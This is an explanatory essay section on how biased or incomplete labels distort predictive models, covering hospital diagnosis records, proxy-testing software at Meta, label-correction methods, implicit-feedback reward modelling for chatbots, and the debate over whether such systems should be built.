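A low count in a set of records can mean that cases are rare or that many go unrecorded, and the records alone can't show which. Suppose a hospital has files on 10,000 insured and 10,000 uninsured patients, with diabetes diagnoses for 840 of the insured and 710 of the uninsured. At least two situations would produce these files.

| | Insured patients | Uninsured patients |
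|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses on file | 840 | 710 |
| Situation 1 | 1,000 cases, 84% diagnosed | 1,000 cases, 71% diagnosed |
| Situation 2 | 840 cases, all diagnosed | 710 cases, all diagnosed |

In situation 1, the hospital should look for the missing cases, especially among the uninsured, who have 290 compared with 160 among the insured. No cases are missing in situation 2, but a model trained and tested on the files would give the same results in both situations. Situation 1 is realistic, since its diagnosis rates match American estimates that *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* cites.

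The hospital needs evidence from outside the files to tell the two situations apart. The most direct way to get it is to measure the construct in a small sample. If the hospital tested the blood of 300 randomly chosen uninsured patients with no diagnosis, it would expect about nine cases in situation 1 and none in situation 2. It could also compare the diagnoses with other records whose gaps have different causes. Failing that, it could use a diagnosis rate from research elsewhere and justify the assumption that it applies to its own patients. Every correction in this section relies on at least one of these methods.

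### How a routine repair can widen the gap

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, showed how ordinary checks can mislead a developer who lacks such evidence. They used the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and trained a model to predict medical costs without using race. Among patients with the same score, White patients later had higher costs, while Black patients had more chronic conditions.

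A developer who looked only at costs would conclude that the model underestimated them for White patients. A standard repair is to add race as a feature, so that the model can fit each group separately. When the researchers did this, costs became about equal at the 55th percentile of the score, the point at which the hospital consulted a patient's doctor. But the gap in chronic conditions grew. With race as a feature, the model probably lowered Black patients' scores because they cost less than equally sick White patients.

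The researchers were able to find the problem using chronic conditions because they treated them as an unbiased proxy for health, meaning one that relates to health in the same way in both groups. A gap in such a proxy is evidence of a gap in health. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that health is equal, because a noisy proxy can hide a gap. In the researchers' simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap.

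Their method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and they don't explain how a developer could find a biased proxy without one. Chronic conditions are only an approximation, since a doctor has to diagnose them.

### Testing for what a model should not predict

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, published in January 2026, proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to observe the construct. The developer chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the construct, and an impermissible one, such as race. The model fails to show discriminant validity if it doesn't predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

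The test first converts the model's score into a separate calibrated probability for each outcome. It then calculates how wrong each probability was for each person, and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted. It shuffles the outcomes many times to check whether the impermissible one ranks worse than chance would explain. A pass is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the impermissible outcome, but a failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

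The paper applies the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race also failed.

However, calibration does not remove the effect of how common each outcome is. In these data, 93% of students were White, so calibration could turn a score that contained no information into a constant guess of 93%, which gives a logarithmic loss of only 0.07 for each White student. The equivalent guess for above-median grades is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 for every student. A useless score would therefore seem to predict race better than grades for the 93% of students who were White.

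The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar, so the concern about race is still justified.

The same weakness makes the paper's second example hard to interpret. The test did not show that the COMPAS risk score predicted rearrest better than it predicted being under 25. But about a fifth of the defendants were under 25 and nearly half were rearrested, so even a useless score would have had a lower loss on age. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for age. The result for race also narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

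Even a clear pass would not show that the label is valid. As the paper acknowledges, a model could predict rearrest much better than race or age even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime.

### How Meta tests its proxies

Companies can often observe the outcome they want, but only late or for a few people. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe software that Meta uses to compare a proxy with such an outcome. It checks the proxy at four levels, and each kind of failure has its own remedy.

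| Level | What it checks | Remedy if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Whether the people with a known outcome resemble the whole population | Give under-represented people more weight, or collect more labels |
| Unit | Whether the proxy matches the outcome for individuals | Subtract a constant error or recalibrate; replace a proxy that can't tell cases apart |
| Estimate | Whether the proxy gives the right average or total | Add the average error found in the labelled sample |
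| Domain | Whether the relation holds across periods, places or experiments | Adjust for the past relation, or widen the margin of error |

Prediction-powered inference is a method for correcting estimates. Suppose diagnosis codes put the diabetes rate among a hospital's patients at 12%. In a random sample of those patients, the codes show 13% but blood tests show 20%. The codes are 7 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the hospital is 19%. This works only if the sample represents all of the hospital's patients. Darmon and colleagues prove that when a proxy, such as the diagnosis codes, was already adequate, the correction makes estimates less accurate on average because it has its own sampling error.

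The researchers' most instructive case concerns scams on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, and 31.9% of the reviewed accounts were scams. But the accounts came from a review queue full of suspicious cases. After the researchers weighted them to resemble the whole platform, the estimated share of scams fell to 3.0%.

Meta was considering three proxies for expert review: a larger human review process and two classifiers based on language models. On the weighted data, the proxies caught only 17% to 32% of the scam accounts. Prediction-powered inference lowered the human process's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%. This was still more than three times the weighted figure of 3.0%, because the method had measured the error on unrepresentative accounts. The weighted figure is uncertain, since a few accounts carried much of the weight. Meta rejected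 all three proxies and started to develop a combined one.

It also rejected every proxy for a measure of advertising quality. The true measure was unavailable for individual users because the data were anonymous, and the rejection kept Meta from deploying a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. These decisions are good evidence that such checks can stop a bad label before a system depends on it. (Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but says that it preserved their relative sizes.)

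Other proxies passed testing, but only for limited uses. One predicted whether customers would eventually fail to pay, which normally takes more than 60 days to learn. In 27 comparisons from past experiments, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect 23 times. Meta now uses it to decide whether an effect is positive or negative, but waits for the real outcome when it needs the exact size.

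The software treats the outcome at the top of this hierarchy as the truth. If a hospital entered next year's payments as that outcome, its model could pass all four levels and still be bad at ranking patients by how sick they are.

### Combining several imperfect labels

The simplest correction is to change the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, which helps if the new label is closer to the construct.

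If no single label is good enough, comparing several can help reveal their errors. Suppose a survey, diagnosis codes and prescription records each classify the same patients as sick or well. Each is right more often than not and is as likely to misclassify a sick patient as a well one. The survey agrees with the codes for 74% of patients and with the prescriptions for 66%, while the codes and prescriptions agree for 62%. If the three make their mistakes independently, these rates are enough to calculate how accurate each one is, without knowing which patients are really sick. The survey must be 90% accurate, the codes 80% and the prescriptions 70%.

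The calculation works only if the three sources make their errors independently. Codes and prescriptions both miss people who never see a doctor, and these shared errors might raise their agreement to 80%. The calculation would then estimate the codes' accuracy at 97% and the survey's at 75%, so the survey would look like the least accurate of the three when it was the most accurate.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a more general version for researchers who use language models to label texts. It corrects later statistical analyses, such as regressions, using three or more imperfect labels instead of a sample with true labels. The labels may share a source of error, such as text length, if the researchers can measure it. With more than three labels, they can also partly test the independence assumption. Egami and Shin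 acknowledge that their method, in exchange for needing no true labels, relies on assumptions about the errors that methods using a sample with true labels don't need. For hospital files, where one missed visit can leave several records empty, a small sample of true labels seems the safer choice.

### Working backwards from the records

A developer can also keep the flawed label and model how it was produced. Given the recording rate r and the false-record rate f, the developer can solve the recording formula for the true probability.

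*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) estimates r and f from *anchors*, which are people or groups whose true risk is already known. Suppose a model trained on hospital records gives each patient a probability of having a condition recorded, and these probabilities range from 5% to 65%. If the patients at 5% certainly don't have the condition, every record of it among them is false, so f is 5%. If the patients at 65% certainly have it, r is 65%. A patient at 35% is halfway between the two, so their true risk is 50%.

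The answer depends on the anchors. If the patients at the top had a true risk of 80%, r would be 80% and the same patient's risk would be 40%. A known average risk for the whole population, perhaps from a national study, can replace either anchor.

Training can then use a corrected loss. In the earlier group B, the true rate is 20% and the files record 60% of true cases and no false ones, so 12 of every 100 patients have a record. The corrected loss counts each of those 12 as 1.67 positive cases and −0.67 negative cases, so the 100 patients contribute 20 positives and 80 negatives, which matches the true rate.

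Decisions can change the error rates, which makes the error harder to correct. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed the data from the Obermeyer study and found that cost wrongly indicated high need for 64% of enrolled patients who didn't have it, compared with 37% of unenrolled ones. Among patients who did have high need, cost missed it in 13% of those enrolled and 39% of those unenrolled. Closer supervision of enrolled patients could explain these differences, since it leads to more bills. The researchers therefore estimate separate error rates for people who received the intervention and people who did not, and adjust for who was likely to receive it.

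The method was tested on simulated data, where the true outcomes were known. The table shows accuracy in predicting what would happen without the intervention. A model trained on the true outcomes was 77% accurate.

| False-record rate / share of true cases missed | No correction for label errors | Corrected with the known error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 40% | 51% | 74% | 69% |
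| 20% / 20% | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| 40% / 0% | 62% | 75% | 65% |

Correcting for label errors helped greatly when most of them went in one direction and their rates were known. It helped much less when the rates had to be estimated, even though the simulation's anchors were exactly right. When both kinds of error were equally common, making no correction worked best, because such errors don't move a 50% cutoff. A developer who suspects label errors should therefore find out their direction before correcting them.

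The method also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. In practice they often differ between groups, as in the diabetes example, and a developer would then need anchors for each group. Guerdan and colleagues say their approach is compatible with methods for handling such differences, but their experiments did not include them.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models* deals with group differences directly. Its diabetes model assumes that each person has an underlying disease severity, and that uninsured people must be sicker than insured people before a doctor diagnoses them. The model can't learn the size of this difference from the diagnoses, so the researchers set it using the outside estimates of undiagnosed diabetes.

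They tested the model on a national health survey that includes blood sugar measurements. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk for everyone, and adding insurance status made their predictions worse overall. The measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests, for both insured and uninsured people. This is good evidence that outside knowledge can correct a label, though the knowledge here was unusually precise and came from blood sugar measurements.

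For crime, nobody has an equivalent of the blood test. The paper recommends a *sensitivity analysis*, in which researchers repeat the predictions under different plausible assumptions. In its simulation of arrests, predictions were biased by neighbourhood if the researchers assumed the wrong relation between policing and offending. If a defendant's predicted risk ranges from 20% to 60% across assumptions that experts find reasonable, the analysis can't identify the right figure, but it shows that a single score would be misleading.

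Corrections of this kind may also require knowing a person's group. The paper warns that using race or another protected characteristic to adjust predictions could violate laws against treating people differently on that basis, even if the adjustment makes the predictions more accurate.

### When users say nothing

Many satisfied users of a chatbot never press a button or copy an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this. In its model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act, so the chance of a copy is p × t, where p is the chance that they like the answer and t is the chance that they are inclined to act.

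Suppose users like 60% of answers to both factual questions and casual messages. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 10% of the casual ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers of each kind.

| | Factual answers | Casual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 480 | 60 |
| Liked but not copied | 120 | 540 |
| Disliked | 400 | 400 |

A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would learn that people like 48% of factual answers and 6% of casual ones. The new method estimates how many uncopied answers people liked, which is 120 out of 520 (23%) for factual answers and 540 out of 940 (57%) for casual ones. Training then counts each uncopied casual answer as 57% liked and 43% disliked, which brings the total for casual answers back to 600 liked out of 1,000.

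To do this, the method trains one model to estimate p and another to estimate t. It uses their current estimates to divide up the uncopied answers, then updates both models and repeats. The researchers tested it on three datasets with explicit ratings, which they hid and replaced with simulated copying. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

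| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best competing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. The new method beat the best of them by a small but consistent margin. The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train chatbots. On one safety benchmark, judged by another AI model, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot scored 0.88 when trained with the new method and 0.77 with the simplest one.

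The simulated copying followed the same rule that the method assumes, so these results don't establish how well it would work on a real log. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated shares of liked and disliked answers are already correct. But the log gives only the product of p and t. Sixty copies from 1,000 casual answers could also mean that users like 10% of the answers and copy 60% of those they like. If the method started from these figures, it would count 4% of the uncopied answers as liked and again estimate 100 liked answers. The copy counts fit that estimate as well as they fit the true figure of 600. If the method settles on one explanation, the reason must be the design of its two models or where their training starts.

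A company could find out whether users liked an answer by asking a random sample of them, much as Meta surveys viewers of Reels. Police can filter patrol records more easily because they already know how often officers visited each area.

The method also assumes that copying always means approval, so a user who copies a mistake to show a colleague counts as satisfied. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback can be misleading and leave the problem to future work.

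### Should some systems not be built?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that many of these systems are unjustified to begin with. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but PredPol does not, because it directs police to places.

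"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, selected eight important applications, and found at least partial evidence that seven objections applied to each. Only one of the seven is a mismatch between the label and the construct, so correcting the label would leave the others unresolved. For example, a good prediction may not indicate what to do, social outcomes are hard to predict, and people change their behaviour to get a better score. The paper concludes that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, whereas at present civil society has to show that it does harm.

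In one of their examples, an imaginary state replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations. Wealth and neighbourhood are strong predictors, so families move house to improve their children's scores, and rejected teenagers can't find out what to change.

The usual reply is that human decision-makers have the same faults. A nurse who chooses whom to call reads the same files as the model, and a judge sees the same arrest record. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that AI should be compared with the people who now make the decisions, not with an ideal. His example is Canada's asylum system, which he says takes about four years to decide a claim. He expects algorithms to be faster and more accurate, even if they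 make mistakes.

Comparing AI with existing decisions is the right approach, but the asylum example shows how hard it is. An algorithm can be faster than officials, but checking whether it is more accurate requires knowing which claimants truly needed protection, and the available records mostly show what officials decided. A model trained on those decisions would copy the officials' errors. It would also fall outside predictive optimization as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues define it, because it would imitate past judgements instead of predicting an outcome.

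The claim that algorithms are easier to repair than people has better support. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected little of the bias in the scores, while changing the label the algorithm was trained to predict removed most of the measured gap in the developer's national data. It would be hard to retrain thousands of doctors as quickly. But the repair depended on outsiders having unusual access to the algorithm's data, and people can notice things that the data leave out.

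Staff could also use simple formulas that they can work out by hand, instead of relying on unaided judgement. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that such formulas are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. For example, a hospital could call every patient with at least three chronic conditions. This rule would still miss undiagnosed illness, but patients and doctors could see how it worked and challenge it.

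Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable where they can meet it at moderate cost. A hospital can test a few hundred patients before it relies on a risk score, and a chatbot company can survey its users. The proposal is harder to apply in criminal justice, where nobody can measure a defendant's true risk of offending even in a small sample. Under it, courts would probably have to give up rearrest scores. Judges would then estimate the same risk from the same arrest records, and nobody knows whether their estimates would be better.
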